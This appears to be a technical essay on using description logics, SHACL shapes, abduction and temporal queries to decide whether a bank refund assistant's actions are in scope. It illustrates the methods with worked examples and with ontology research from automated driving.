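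The example breaks a step in the proof but doesn't show that the original algorithm gives wrong answers. Ileri and colleagues leave open whether the unmodified algorithm is complete. Its soundness was never in doubt, so if it is incomplete, the only errors would be missed conclusions. A gate that requires proof of permission would then err by refusing permitted actions.

For a bank, the larger worry is that the code that reasons about numbers and strings is unverified, because Ileri and colleagues found the published methods too complex to formalise for this version. The bank's spending limits would depend on that code. The number system in the 2005 paper includes "equal to" and "greater than" but not "at most", so the bank could define large refunds in VEL but not small ones.

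VEL is also too slow, for now, to use while a customer waits for 80 euros. Ileri and colleagues timed it on random knowledge bases with 20 class names, 10 roles and 20 individuals. One with 30 class inclusions took 278 seconds, and one with 40 role inclusions took 2,732 seconds, about 45 minutes. Another with 30 role inclusions took only 6 seconds, so structure mattered more than size. They attribute much of the delay to storing the tables in a way that made the proofs simpler, and a better storage method should help.

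Another approach is to run a fast, unverified reasoner and check its proof with a small, separate program. Ileri and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Baader, Koopmann and Tinelli that does this with proofs extracted from ELK, a fast reasoner for OWL 2 EL. The system adds time and memory to each query, and it doesn't handle numbers or strings. The method suits a gate that allows a refund only when there is a proof that it is permitted, because each refund would come with a short derivation that anyone could recheck. It helps less with consistency. To show that no contradiction exists, the reasoner would have to supply a model of the whole knowledge base, and the checker would have to confirm that every axiom holds in it.

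## Deciding whether a request is in scope when facts are missing

Even a bug-free reasoner depends on the facts it is given, and a bank's records have gaps. Description logic makes the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown. Database queries usually make the closed-world assumption, which treats anything absent from the records as false. If no record shows that a customer called Bo passed the identity check, a database query will list Bo as unverified, while a reasoner will draw no conclusion about whether Bo passed.

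A question about scope therefore has three possible answers. Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues (1993), in *Queries, Rules and Definitions as Epistemic Statements in Concept Languages*, define the answer to a query as YES if it is true in every model of the knowledge base, NO if it is false in every model, and UNKNOWN otherwise. For a request r and the bank's knowledge base K, this gives three verdicts:

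```
permitted       K ⊨ PermittedAction(r)
excluded        K ⊨ ¬PermittedAction(r)
undetermined    neither
```

A reasoner can classify a request r with two consistency tests, one adding ¬PermittedAction(r) to the knowledge base and the other adding PermittedAction(r) instead. If only the first addition causes a contradiction, r is permitted. If only the second does, r is excluded. If neither does, r is undetermined. If both do, the knowledge base was already inconsistent, and the tests can't classify r.

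### Four requests to the bank

Bo asks for 80 euros back, and the bank's systems record three facts:

```
Refund(r2)
amount(r2, 80)
requestedBy(r2, bo)
```

The verdict is undetermined because r2 is a permitted action in some models, where Bo is a verified customer, but not in others, where Bo is not verified and nobody else requested the refund.

Suppose an employee then finds that Bo failed the identity check and adds ¬VerifiedCustomer(bo). The status of r2 is still undetermined, because a permitted action needs at least one verified requester and nothing rules out a second requester besides Bo. Keet describes the same problem in a family ontology that states that Julia has at least three children but names only John. Contrary to what people expect, the ontology is consistent, because a model can contain children whom the ontology doesn't name.

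The bank can rule out a second requester by declaring requestedBy functional. Bo is then the only requester, and r2 is excluded.

This declaration takes the bank outside OWL 2 EL, and it can make a reasoner treat two customers as one person. A pair of narrower axioms avoids both problems:

```
VerifiedCustomer ⊓ UnverifiedCustomer ⊑ ⊥
PermittedAction ⊓ ∃requestedBy.UnverifiedCustomer ⊑ ⊥
```

If the employee records UnverifiedCustomer(bo), r2 is excluded because one of its requesters is unverified, however many other requesters it has. The drawback is that a small refund with one verified and one unverified requester now makes the knowledge base inconsistent.

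Next, Ana, whom the bank has verified, asks for 250 euros. Her request, r4, is over the limit of 100, but the bank's three axioms don't determine whether it is in scope, because they allow r4 to have a second amount, such as 60. Once the bank declares amount functional, r4 can have no amount other than 250, so it is out of scope.

When facts are missing, exclusion is harder to prove than permission. To prove that a refund is permitted, a reasoner needs one suitable amount and one suitable requester. To exclude it, the reasoner must prove that no suitable amount or no suitable requester exists. ¬∃requestedBy.VerifiedCustomer is equivalent to ∀requestedBy.¬VerifiedCustomer, which is a claim about every requester, recorded or not. A list of recorded requesters cannot prove that claim unless an axiom limits who else could have made the request.

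Finally, Ana asks which fund she should buy, and the software records InvestmentAdvice(a1). The reasoner can exclude this request without any facts about who asked, because the TBox entails that no permitted action is investment advice.

But that worked only because somebody had thought of investment advice. If Ana had asked for a taxi, the software might have recorded TaxiBooking(b1). No axiom states that a taxi booking isn't a refund, so whether her request was in scope would be undetermined. Almost everything is outside a refund assistant's intended scope, but the ontology excludes only what its axioms rule out as a permitted action. The bank could add a class OtherRequest, disjoint from Refund, but a person or program would have to assign the taxi booking to it.

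### Refusing, asking or allowing

The operator still has to decide how to handle Bo's request. A gate that stops every action it cannot prove to be permitted will refuse the refund. If Bo is in fact a verified customer, Bo then goes without 80 euros that the bank's own policy allows. If the operator instead allows undetermined requests, the bank, or the customer whose account an impostor is using, bears the loss from a mistake. The assistant can also ask for the missing fact, but this takes time and helps only if the answer is reliable. The answer has to come from the identity check, because an impostor who is asked "Have you been verified?" will say yes.

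A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose Bo is genuine with probability p. Wrongly refusing a customer costs the bank 10 euros in goodwill, wrongly paying an impostor costs 80, and an identity check costs 1 and is always right. The expected costs are then:

```
refuse    10p
allow     80(1 − p)
ask       1
```

At p = 0.95, the expected cost is 9.50 for refusing, 4 for allowing and 1 for asking, so the bank should ask. At p = 0.99, allowing has the lowest expected cost, at 0.80, though the bank must still make the check if the law requires it. The ontology and the recorded facts are the same in both cases. Entailment depends only on whether a statement holds in all models, not on how likely each model is or what a mistake would cost.

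The assistant should also reply differently to undetermined and excluded requests, so the operator needs a gate that returns more than yes or no. Because entailment is monotonic, no new fact can turn an excluded request into a permitted one without making the knowledge base inconsistent. The assistant can therefore tell Ana definitively that it won't give investment advice. Bo's refund could still turn out to be permitted or excluded, so the assistant should tell Bo that an identity check is needed.

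### Treating some records as complete

The simplest closed-world remedy is to add the negation of every basic fact that the knowledge base doesn't entail. This can cause contradictions. Suppose a damaged record shows that either Cy or Di passed the identity check, but not which. The knowledge base doesn't entail that Cy passed or that Di passed, so the remedy adds that neither did, which contradicts the record.

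A more careful approach closes only some of the vocabulary. Lutz, Seylan and Wolter (2018), in *The Data Complexity of Ontology-Mediated Queries with Closed Predicates*, study ontologies in which certain concepts and roles contain exactly what is listed in the data, while the rest may contain more. One example is a geographic database such as OpenStreetMap, with complete map data but incomplete annotations. If the bank closes VerifiedCustomer, Bo is definitely unverified, but r2 remains undetermined because Ana might have requested it too. If the bank also closes requestedBy, r2 is excluded.

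Closing requestedBy also helps with r3, the refund whose requester nobody recorded. The mistaken axiom that everything the assistant does is permitted now makes the knowledge base inconsistent, instead of leading the reasoner to infer a verified requester for r3, so the auditor gets an error. Unfortunately, the reasoner then can't give a useful answer about any other refund until somebody fixes r3.

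Closed predicates can also make reasoning much slower. In EL, the time to answer a fixed conjunctive query normally grows only polynomially with the data, and DL-Lite does better still. Lutz and colleagues explain that closed predicates can make the problem coNP-hard even in these small languages. This happens because closing a predicate reintroduces disjunction ("or"). If every refund must have a requester from a bank's closed list of a thousand customers, the requester is the first customer, or the second, or the third, and so on.

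For EL and the main DL-Lite languages, Lutz and colleagues give a fast test of whether a particular ontology and choice of closed predicates keeps every query tractable. Unfortunately, the tractable combinations are exactly those where closing the predicates doesn't change any answers, unless the data contradict the ontology. A single query can still be easy to answer. If the bank closes Refund, amount, requestedBy and VerifiedCustomer, its gate can run as an ordinary database query, which makes little use of the ontology while the assistant is running.

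The more serious problem is that the records may be incomplete. Suppose Bo passed the identity check at a branch this morning, but the record won't arrive until tonight. Until then, with VerifiedCustomer closed, the reasoner wrongly infers that Bo is unverified, instead of leaving Bo's status undetermined, as it would if the class were open.

### Asking what the knowledge base can prove

Donini and colleagues leave the knowledge base open and instead add an epistemic operator to the query. The operator restricts a class or role to what holds in every model. They write it K, but K already denotes the knowledge base here, so the formulas below use KNOWN.

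In one of their examples, an ontology entails that at least one graduate student is enrolled in a certain course, but doesn't identify the student. The answer to "Is a graduate student enrolled?" is YES. The answer to "Is there someone who is known to be enrolled and known to be a graduate student?" is NO. For the bank, the corresponding query about Bo's refund is:

```
(∃KNOWN requestedBy.KNOWN VerifiedCustomer)(r2)
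```

The answer is NO, whereas without KNOWN it would be UNKNOWN. The operator can also describe the undetermined requests as a class:

```
¬KNOWN PermittedAction ⊓ ¬KNOWN ¬PermittedAction
```

An auditor could use this to list every request that the ontology failed to settle.

The same operator can express integrity constraints, which are conditions on what the records contain. Mehdi and Rudolph (2011), in *Revisiting Semantics for Epistemic Extensions of Description Logics*, point out that an ontology may state that every wine is dry, off-dry or sweet without containing the sweetness of a particular wine. Their constraint tests whether each known wine has a known sweetness. The bank could similarly test whether each known refund has a known requester:

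```
KNOWN Refund ⊑ ∃KNOWN requestedBy.⊤
```

The bank would run this as a query rather than add it as an axiom. The test fails because of r3, but the knowledge base stays consistent, so Ana's 80-euro refund can go ahead.

These queries are nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can invalidate an answer that relied on its absence. In another of Mehdi and Rudolph's examples, a search for white wines not known to come from a French region returns an Australian Riesling. If somebody adds a fact placing that wine in a French region, the search no longer returns it.

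Queries with KNOWN also miss some valid conclusions. Suppose Cy and Di jointly requested a refund of 80 euros and one of them is verified, but the bank doesn't know which. The refund is permitted either way, and an ordinary reasoner can prove this by considering both cases. But the query that looks for a known requester who is known to be verified returns NO. Donini and colleagues consider this loss reasonable in many applications, because case analysis makes queries coNP-hard in general, while queries with KNOWN before both the role and the concept take polynomial time in the size of the knowledge base.

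OWL has no epistemic operator. Mehdi and Rudolph reported in 2011 that reasoners didn't support one either, so they built a program, EQuIKa, that turns each epistemic query into a series of ordinary ones. They also had to fix the operator's traditional definition. It required infinitely many objects, so any ontology that allowed only finitely many had no models and entailed everything.

### One SHACL shape on the same data

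A bank that wants a standard tool for closed-world checks can use SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft of the new version, describes how a program called a processor tests a file of recorded facts against conditions called shapes. Here is a shape for the bank's refunds:

```
ex:RefundShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass ex:Refund ;
  sh:property [
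    sh:path ex:amount ;
    sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:maxInclusive 100
  ] ;
  sh:property [
    sh:path ex:requestedBy ;
    sh:minCount 1 ; sh:maxCount 1 ;
    sh:class ex:VerifiedCustomer
  ] .
```

Every recorded refund must have exactly one amount, of at most 100, and exactly one requester, listed in the file as a verified customer. The table compares the results with the reasoner's verdicts, assuming r3 was for 80 euros.

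| Request | Three axioms alone | With amount and requestedBy functional | SHACL shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1: 80 for Ana, verified | permitted | permitted | passes |
| r2: 80 for Bo, status unrecorded | undetermined | undetermined | fails on Bo's class |
| r2: 80 for Bo, recorded as unverified | undetermined | excluded | fails on Bo's class |
| r3: 80, requester unrecorded | undetermined | undetermined | fails on number of requesters |
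| r4: 250 for Ana, verified | undetermined | excluded | fails on amount |
| a1: investment advice | excluded | excluded | not tested |

The investment advice was the easiest case for the reasoner, but the shape misses it because a processor tests only the items that a shape targets, and this shape targets refunds. If the file contained only a1, the processor would report that the file conforms. The bank needs a second shape that targets every proposed action and requires it to be a refund. That shape would also stop the taxi booking, which the reasoner couldn't exclude.

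SHACL can also check two rules that caused trouble for description logic. The draft's sh:lessThanOrEquals can require that a refund is no larger than the charge it reverses, and its sh:equals can require that the money goes back to the account that paid the charge. A SHACL processor can check these rules because it only compares the finite sets of values in the file and doesn't have to consider every possible model. If the file doesn't contain the original charge, though, the amount comparison can't fail and the refund passes, so the shape must separately require a charge.

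In exchange, the bank loses most of the reasoning. By default, a processor follows subclass links in the data but doesn't apply definitions such as the one for SmallRefund. W3C allows processors to draw inferences before validating but doesn't require it. Validation also tests only one file at a time, so it can't prove that no permitted action will ever be investment advice.

The table also shows that Bo's refund fails in the same way whether the bank has no record of an identity check or a record that Bo failed it. The bank can distinguish the two cases by storing each customer's status as a value, "verified" or "unverified". One condition would give a warning if no status exists. Another would report a violation if the recorded status is anything other than "verified". The assistant could then ask for the missing information when it gets a warning and refuse when it gets a violation. It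 would have to read the severity of each result, because by default the draft counts both as failures to conform.

### Is open-world logic the wrong tool for permissions?

A security engineer might object to using open-world logic here. The bank itself does the verification, so if it has no record of it, the verification almost certainly didn't happen. A cautious gate refuses both undetermined and excluded requests, so distinguishing between them seems pointless. Mistakes are also easy to make in a language that doesn't automatically treat 250 euros as over a limit of 100.

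The usual reply is that an undetermined verdict can lead an auditor to the missing facts. The technique for finding them is called abduction. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) describes it as a way to explain missing conclusions and to suggest repairs for incomplete knowledge bases. Given a TBox T, an ABox A and a desired conclusion Φ, the task is to find a set of facts H, called a hypothesis, such that

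```
⟨T, A ∪ H⟩ ⊨ Φ
```

For Bo's refund, Φ is PermittedAction(r2), and one hypothesis is VerifiedCustomer(bo). The auditor now knows what to check.

Other hypotheses are less helpful. PermittedAction(r2) would work, but only because it is the conclusion itself. requestedBy(r2, ana) would also work, because Ana is verified, but adding it would falsify the record. Haak, Koopmann and Mahmood (2025) note in *Why not?* that restricting the vocabulary of H can prevent trivial hypotheses. If the bank allows only facts about who is a VerifiedCustomer, the smallest hypothesis left is that Bo is one.

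The restriction must be looser for r3 because its requester is missing. Koopmann (2021) studies hypotheses that may introduce new individuals in *Signature-Based Abduction with Fresh Individuals and Complex Concepts for Description Logics*. Such a hypothesis could state that some unnamed x requested r3 and is verified. Without new individuals, a program would have to suggest somebody already on file, such as Ana, as the requester.

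Abduction can also expose a missing axiom. If the bank forgot to declare amount functional, a program that could handle numbers might return the hypothesis that Ana's request for 250 euros also has an amount of 60, which would make it permitted. An auditor reading this will see that the ontology allows a refund to have two amounts.

Records can also conflict. Suppose one system lists Bo as verified and another as unverified. The knowledge base is now inconsistent and entails that every refund is permitted. Haak and colleagues work with repairs, which are the largest consistent subsets of the ABox. Here there are two repairs, each omitting one of the conflicting entries. Bo's refund is permitted in only one of them, while Ana's refund of 80 is permitted in both. Under "brave" semantics, a conclusion counts if it follows in at least one repair, so both refunds are permitted. Under the stricter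 AR semantics, it must follow in all of them, so only Ana's is. A bank's gate should use AR semantics, although in EL with ⊥, finding a hypothesis in a restricted vocabulary can be harder under AR than under brave semantics.

This answers only part of the objection. The SHACL report also identifies r2 as the failing refund and Bo as the requester who isn't listed as verified, so an auditor gains little from abduction for a rule this simple. Abduction is more useful when a conclusion can follow from several definitions, because a failed check on one record doesn't show the other ways to satisfy the policy.

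The engineer is right about facts that the bank itself creates, provided its records are up to date. The argument is weaker for facts about the outside world. Having no fraud report doesn't show that a charge was genuine, and having no death certificate doesn't show that an account holder is alive. A bank would do well to treat a statement missing from its records as false only if it concerns something the bank itself creates, and as unknown otherwise.

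A SHACL check can also run before the reasoner. Suppose the check confirms that every refund has one amount and one requester, and that every requester has a recorded status of verified or unverified. If amount and requestedBy are functional, the reasoner can then decide whether each refund is in scope, since the amount is either within the limit or over it and the requester is either verified or not. The check can confirm that Bo's status is on file, but not that it is correct.

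## Actions and events over time: evidence from automated driving

A bank may want its assistant to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, but its ontology cannot express the order of those two events. Suppose the assistant refunds Ana 80 euros at two o'clock and checks her identity at three. That evening, an auditor loads the day's facts, which include the refund r1 of 80 euros, a request from Ana and VerifiedCustomer(ana), so the reasoner will prove that r1 is a permitted action. An interpretation describes a single state of the world, and the ABox does not record when each fact became true.

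A gate running at two o'clock would have blocked the payment, because the ABox did not yet contain VerifiedCustomer(ana). But this protection depends on when the software queries the reasoner. No axiom specifies the order of events, so an auditor can't confirm the rule by reading the TBox.

The bank could store times as numbers, but OWL 2 has no standard way to compare two numbers attached to the same case. It could also treat events as individuals and link them by roles such as "before" and "during", but some facts about time still couldn't be expressed. Suppose a phone call ends when an identity check begins, and the check takes place during a branch visit. The call must then have ended during the visit, but it could have started before the visit did, at the same moment or later. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) point out in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition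 of Criticality for Automated Driving* that SROIQ cannot express this kind of rule, because its conclusion joins roles with "or".

### Preconditions and effects

The situation calculus, an established formalism for reasoning about actions and what they change, uses full first-order logic, so reasoning in it is undecidable. *Integrating Description Logics and Action Formalisms* (Baader, Lutz and colleagues, 2005) describes actions in description logic instead, which makes reasoning decidable. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it takes place, and effects, which hold afterwards. An effect can depend on a condition. Anything the effects don't mention stays the same unless the modeller lists it as free to change.

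In their example, a person a opens a British bank account, b, and then claims child benefit for a child, c. With some names shortened, the two actions are:

```
open account
    before:   Eligible(a), (∃holds.ProofOfAddress)(a)
    after:    holds(a, b)
              if a holds an employer's letter:   CreditAccount(b)
              otherwise:                         NoCreditAccount(b)

claim benefit
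    before:   parentOf(a, c), (∃holds.BankAccount)(a)
    after:    receivesBenefitFor(a, c)
```

The TBox defines BankAccount as CreditAccount ⊔ NoCreditAccount.

A sequence of actions is executable if the preconditions of each action are certain to hold when that action is performed. Projection means deciding whether a given statement is certain to hold after the sequence. Suppose we know that *a* lives permanently in the UK, has an electricity contract and is a parent of *c*, but not whether *a* has a letter from an employer. According to the TBox, *a* is eligible and the contract counts as proof of address, so *a* can open the account *b*. The account comes with a credit card only if *a* has the letter. Either way, *b* is a bank account, so *a* can then claim the benefit and is certain to receive it. The reverse order is not executable, because *a* is not known to have a bank account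 at the start.

The refund rule fits the same pattern:

```
check identity
    before:   (∃presents.Document)(ana)
    after:    if Ana presents a genuine document:   VerifiedCustomer(ana)

pay refund
    before:   SmallRefund(r1), requestedBy(r1, ana), VerifiedCustomer(ana)
    after:    Paid(r1)
```

If the bank knows that Ana's passport is genuine, it can prove that the assistant can check and then pay, but not pay first. If the bank doesn't know this, neither order is executable, because the check might fail. The assistant would have to run the check and add the result to the ABox before anyone could prove that the payment may go ahead.

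Actions can also make a fact stop being true. The bank could add an action that ends Ana's session and removes her verified status. In an ordinary knowledge base, adding ¬VerifiedCustomer(ana) to the existing facts would only cause a contradiction.

Baader and colleagues decide projection by giving every concept and role a second copy that describes the world after the action. Paid(r1) describes r1 before the payment, and Paid′(r1) describes it afterward. Additional axioms specify what the action changes and keep everything else the same. Projection then becomes an ordinary consistency test, in which the reasoner adds the negation of the expected result, ¬Paid′(r1), and checks for a contradiction.

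The difficulty of the problem depends on the language. For ALC it is PSpace-complete, meaning that a program needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though perhaps exponential time. With counting and inverse roles, it becomes co-NExpTime-complete. These results assume that the TBox contains only non-circular definitions. The languages also lack numeric values, so the bank's code would have to label r1 as a SmallRefund. More powerful effects make reasoning undecidable.

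*Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) notes that the executability and projection tests both require somebody to supply the sequence of actions. An auditor can use them to check one transcript, but not to prove that no sequence of allowed actions refunds the same charge twice.

### Temporal operators and undecidability

To describe many possible sequences at once, logicians add operators from linear temporal logic, or LTL, which treats time as a series of steps.

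| Notation | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| ○φ | φ holds at the next step |
| ♢φ | φ holds now or at some later step |
| □φ | φ holds now and at every later step |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step until then |

Lutz, Wolter and Zakharyashev (2008), in *Temporal Description Logics*, survey languages that allow these operators inside concepts. One of their axioms concerns countries that join the European Union:

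```
¬EUMember ⊓ ♢EUMember ⊑ ♢(EUCandidate U EUMember)
```

A country that is outside the EU now but will be a member later must at some point become a candidate and remain one until it joins. The bank could write its own rule in the same style. Let Cleared be the class of refunds whose requester has passed the identity check:

```
Unpaid ⊓ ♢Paid ⊑ ¬Paid U Cleared
```

An unpaid refund that the bank will eventually pay must stay unpaid until it is cleared.

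Reasoning with a general TBox remains ExpTime-complete when these operators are added to ALC. However, Lutz, Wolter and Zakharyaschev show that it becomes undecidable with even a single rigid role, meaning a role whose links never change. A modeller could easily want one. The role requestedBy is a natural candidate, since the person who requested a refund stays the same.

The proof uses a tiling problem, which asks whether copies of given types of square tile with coloured edges can cover an infinite grid so that touching edges match and one chosen type appears infinitely often in the bottom row. No algorithm can decide this in every case. To encode the grid, the proof uses an axiom that gives every object an r-link to something, which creates an endless chain of objects. Because r is rigid, the same chain exists at every time step, so the chain and time form the two directions of the grid.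 Further axioms give each object one tile at each step and make neighbouring colours match. A reasoner that could handle all such axioms could therefore solve the tiling problem, so no such reasoner can exist. If the TBox contains only non-circular definitions, it can't create the endless chain, and reasoning is decidable again, though it can still take an enormous amount of computation.

*LTL over Description Logic Axioms* (Baader, Ghilardi and Lutz, 2008) applies temporal operators to whole statements instead of using them inside concepts. *Temporalizing Ontology-Based Data Access* (Baader, Borgwardt and Lippmann, 2013) extends this idea to database queries. One TBox holds at every time step, and each step has its own ABox, which may be incomplete. A hospital could use such a query to find male patients who had hypertension at some earlier time, even if the records contain only blood-pressure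 readings, because the ontology links high blood pressure to hypertension. Over ALC, answering these queries is ExpTime-complete without rigid names and 2-ExpTime-complete with rigid roles. So the bank could keep requestedBy rigid without losing decidability, but answering a query could take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

Business rules often contain deadlines as well. *Metric Temporal Extensions of DL-Lite and Interval-Rigid Names* (2018) gives the example that a person who enrols must pay within three months. Metric operators express the deadline by attaching a range of time steps to the diamond, as in ♢[0,3].

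### Operational design domains

Automated driving offers some of the most detailed evidence on how ontologies handle changing situations. Engineers describe the limits of a driving system by its operational design domain, which *A Comprehensive Review on Ontologies for Scenario-based Testing* (Zipfl, Koch and Zöllner, 2023) defines as the operating conditions under which the system should function. A traffic-jam assistant might have a domain of motorways, dry weather and speeds below 60 km/h. A fully automated car, at the highest of the five levels of driving automation, has an unlimited domain.

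One way to describe a domain is to list its dimensions, such as road type and weather, with the values allowed for each. Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021) observe in *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* that such a list cannot capture an unusual situation that depends on earlier events. Many rare situations also fall outside the description because nobody thought to include them. They add that, in industry, a car that leaves its domain often triggers a request for remote assistance.

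The bank could define a similar domain for its assistant: personal accounts, charges in euros, conversations in English, and a working connection to the identity service. If any of these conditions failed, the assistant would hand the conversation to an employee. The scope of action also has to include rules about the assistant's own behaviour, because these conditions cover only its surroundings. A car can run a red light without leaving its operational design domain, and the assistant can pay 5,000 euros to a stranger while all these conditions are met.

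### An ontology built from risk factors

Westhofen and colleagues built the Automotive Urban Traffic Ontology, or A.U.T.O., to describe city traffic for safety engineers. It consists of 26 OWL 2 files and, by a later count, contains 1,449 axioms, 676 concepts and 213 roles. Its upper structure is organized into six layers: roads, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information.

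The modellers chose the ontology's contents by starting from risk factors, which they call criticality phenomena. A risk factor is any condition, or combination of conditions, associated with greater danger to the people involved, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car. Earlier research had catalogued roughly 300 of them in ordinary language, and the prototype formalises 16. For each, the modellers gather the meaning from laws, standards and experts, then define the concepts it needs in terms of simpler ones until they reach basic concepts that a camera or a program can detect in the data.

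One risk factor is a cyclist who wrongly rides across a pedestrian crossing. Under German traffic rules, cyclists have right of way there only if they dismount. The modellers therefore defined a cyclist as a human who rides a bicycle, and riding as being mounted on something. They also had to represent time, which they did with scenes. Each scene is a snapshot of the traffic, and the ontology treats it as an individual. Their rule applies if a cyclist is on a pavement or similar lane in one scene and on the crossing in the next, while a driver approaches on an intersecting path. The cyclist in each scene is a separate individual too, so a role called identical_to connects them. Because description logic alone couldn't track the cyclist between scenes, the modellers wrote this as a rule with variables.

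This procedure gives every concept a documented reason. A reviewer who wonders why the ontology distinguishes an e-scooter from a bicycle can look up the risk factor that depends on the difference. A bank could justify its concepts in the same way, using its past losses and complaints. Westhofen and colleagues also hope to approach completeness by adding a new risk factor whenever recordings contain a near-accident that no known factor explains. This assumes that there are finitely many risk factors and that each leaves recognisable traces in the data.

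Some of the 16 definitions are deliberately approximate. "Misconduct" is too broad to define exactly, so the modellers listed some sufficient conditions, such as driving at night without lights. The reasoner will recognise those cases and miss others. For "a pedestrian or cyclist with access to the road", they accepted anyone within four metres of a lane, including people who don't intend to cross. A bank should define PermittedAction only by sufficient conditions, so that any omitted case blocks a refund instead of releasing one.

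### From measurements to concepts

The recordings contain positions, speeds and shapes, whereas the axioms refer to concepts such as Pedestrian and Occlusion. Python code calculates which concepts and roles apply to the recorded data and adds them to the ABox. It adds is_near when two objects are less than four metres apart, and marks rain as heavy at 10 mm an hour or more. It also uses geometry to calculate whether one vehicle hides another.

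The code and the reasoner run alternately until the code has nothing more to add. If a pedestrian stands three metres from a lane, the code adds that the pedestrian is near it, and the reasoner infers that the pedestrian is a road user with road access. The code may then calculate something new from the inferred facts. The reasoner can't check the geometry or the four-metre limit, just as it can't check the limit of 100 when the bank's code tests it. Westhofen and colleagues would prefer to have such calculations inside the logic.

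Recordings also become large quickly. A busy urban scene might contain 80 moving objects and 200 fixed ones. At three scenes a second, a 30-second recording would contain 25,200 individuals and about 635 million possible pairs. To keep the size manageable, the program reasons about each scene separately, then joins the scenes and keeps only the individuals that matter for rules about time.

### The test at four intersections

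The test used the inD dataset, which contains drone recordings of more than 11,500 road users at four intersections in Aachen, Germany. Westhofen and colleagues selected four short scenarios from each intersection, 16 in all, with 361 road users. They sampled one scene per second, which gave 183 scenes over about three minutes of traffic.

The reasoner inferred 114,922 risk factors, an average of 628 per scene. In most of them, something blocked a road user's view of traffic infrastructure, such as a lane marking. There were between 13 and 48 of these per road user in each scene, depending on the intersection. Strong braking, a much clearer sign of danger, averaged 0.003 per road user per scene at one intersection and never occurred at the other three.

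A safety engineer could make little use of 628 warnings a second. Westhofen and colleagues question whether their definitions are specific enough when they discuss a single recorded conflict, where the count was also high. The test counted inferences but didn't measure how many a human expert would have accepted as real risks. A small statistical check was also discouraging, with a correlation of only 0.04 (on a scale from −1 to 1) between blocked views and intersecting paths among pairs of a car and a pedestrian. Only eight of those pairs had intersecting paths.

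The program made the opposite error in the single conflict. A car approaches a pedestrian hidden behind parked vehicles, and the driver brakes hard when the pedestrian appears. The program correctly reported the blocked view, the high relative speed, the parked vehicles and the small distance. It did not report strong braking, because the car's deceleration was just below the threshold of 4.61 m/s².

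A refund of 100.01 euros is out of scope because the bank chose 100 as the limit. The braking threshold of 4.61 m/s² is a poor substitute for what the engineers care about, since braking slightly below it is almost as dangerous as braking slightly above it. The bank would have the same problem if it tried to define suspicious behaviour by a number, such as five refund requests in a month.

Westhofen and colleagues tested the 16 scenarios only for risk factors that a reasoner can recognise within one scene, so the results provide no evidence about the cyclist rule or any other rule that spans several scenes. They also propose that a monitor in a car could check whether the current situation fits the ontology's assumptions and lies within the operational design domain. A pedestrian moving at 40 km/h, for example, might contradict the assumptions. This use is the closest to an assistant's gate,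 but they did not test it. Westhofen and colleagues leave open whether the method could work live, with a deadline for each answer and uncertain data from the car's own sensors.

### Queries over a sequence of snapshots

Two years later, members of the same group developed a method for recognising situations that unfold over time. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2024), in *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition*, start from one ontology and a finite sequence of databases, D₀ to Dₙ, one for each time step. Their metric temporal conjunctive queries, or MTCQs, use ordinary conjunctive queries as building blocks. This one finds everyone who drives a vehicle:

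```
∃v. Vehicle(v) ∧ drives(x, v)
```

The variable x stands for the answers, while v only has to exist. A user can combine such queries with "not", "and" and U, and can attach time limits to U. For example, Φ U[2,5] Ψ requires Ψ to hold between two and five steps from now. The other operators, including "or", ♢ and □, are abbreviations. An individual is a certain answer if the query holds for it in every sequence of interpretations that fits the ontology and the data.

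Their introductory example has two axioms and two time steps:

```
Driver ≡ Human ⊓ ∃drives.Vehicle
Driver ⊓ Pedestrian ⊑ ⊥

step 0    Human(h), drives(h, v), Vehicle(v)
step 1    (no data)
```

The query ♢¬Pedestrian(x) matches anyone who is not a pedestrian at some step. At step 0, h is a human who drives a vehicle, which makes h a driver. No driver is a pedestrian, so h is a certain answer.

The query □¬Pedestrian(x) returns individuals who are not pedestrians at any step. It no longer returns h, because the data for step 1 are empty and h could have got out of the car. A system that treated missing facts as false would conclude that h was never a pedestrian. A safety rule such as "slow down unless you are sure that no pedestrians are present" depends on distinguishing missing facts from false ones.

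Deciding whether a query with no answer variables holds is ExpTime-complete over ALC. The problem is in ExpTime because these queries translate efficiently into the language of Baader, Borgwardt and Lippmann, and it is ExpTime-hard because it includes ordinary ALC reasoning, which is already ExpTime-hard.

### A bank log with a missing entry

An auditor can use the same method to ask whether the assistant cleared a refund before paying it. Suppose the log for refund r5 has lost an entry:

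```
step 0    Unpaid(r5)
step 1    (entry missing)
step 2    Unpaid(r5), Cleared(r5)
step 3    Paid(r5)
```

The ontology contains the axiom Unpaid ⊓ Paid ⊑ ⊥, and the query is:

```
¬Paid(x) U Cleared(x)
```

As with the integrity constraints, the auditor should run this as a query, not add it as an axiom.

At step 0, r5 is unpaid, and at step 2 it is cleared. But r5 is not a certain answer, because in some models the bank paid it at step 1, before the check. The auditor also cannot prove that the assistant broke the rule, because in other models r5 was still unpaid at step 1, so the verdict is undetermined. If somebody recovers the missing entry and it contains Unpaid(r5), r5 becomes a certain answer.

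A bank employee might object that r5 was still unpaid at step 2, so the bank can't have paid it at step 1. This is a reasonable inference, but it relies on payments being permanent. The TBox applies to each step separately and can't state that. The auditor can put the assumption into the query instead:

```
♢(Paid(x) ∧ ○¬Paid(x)) ∨ (¬Paid(x) U Cleared(x))
```

We use this query to check whether the bank reversed a payment or the check came first. Now r5 is a certain answer, because one of these holds in either case. If the bank paid r5 at step 1, it must have reversed the payment by step 2. If it didn't pay r5 at step 1, r5 stayed unpaid until it was cleared. If the bank has never reversed a payment, the auditor can conclude that the check came first.

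A closed-world check would have passed the original log without flagging the gap, because it treats a missing payment entry as meaning that no payment was made. If the log had lost the record of the identity check instead, the same method would have reported a violation. Treating missing facts as false can therefore make the check of an ordering rule too strict or too lenient, depending on which entry is missing.

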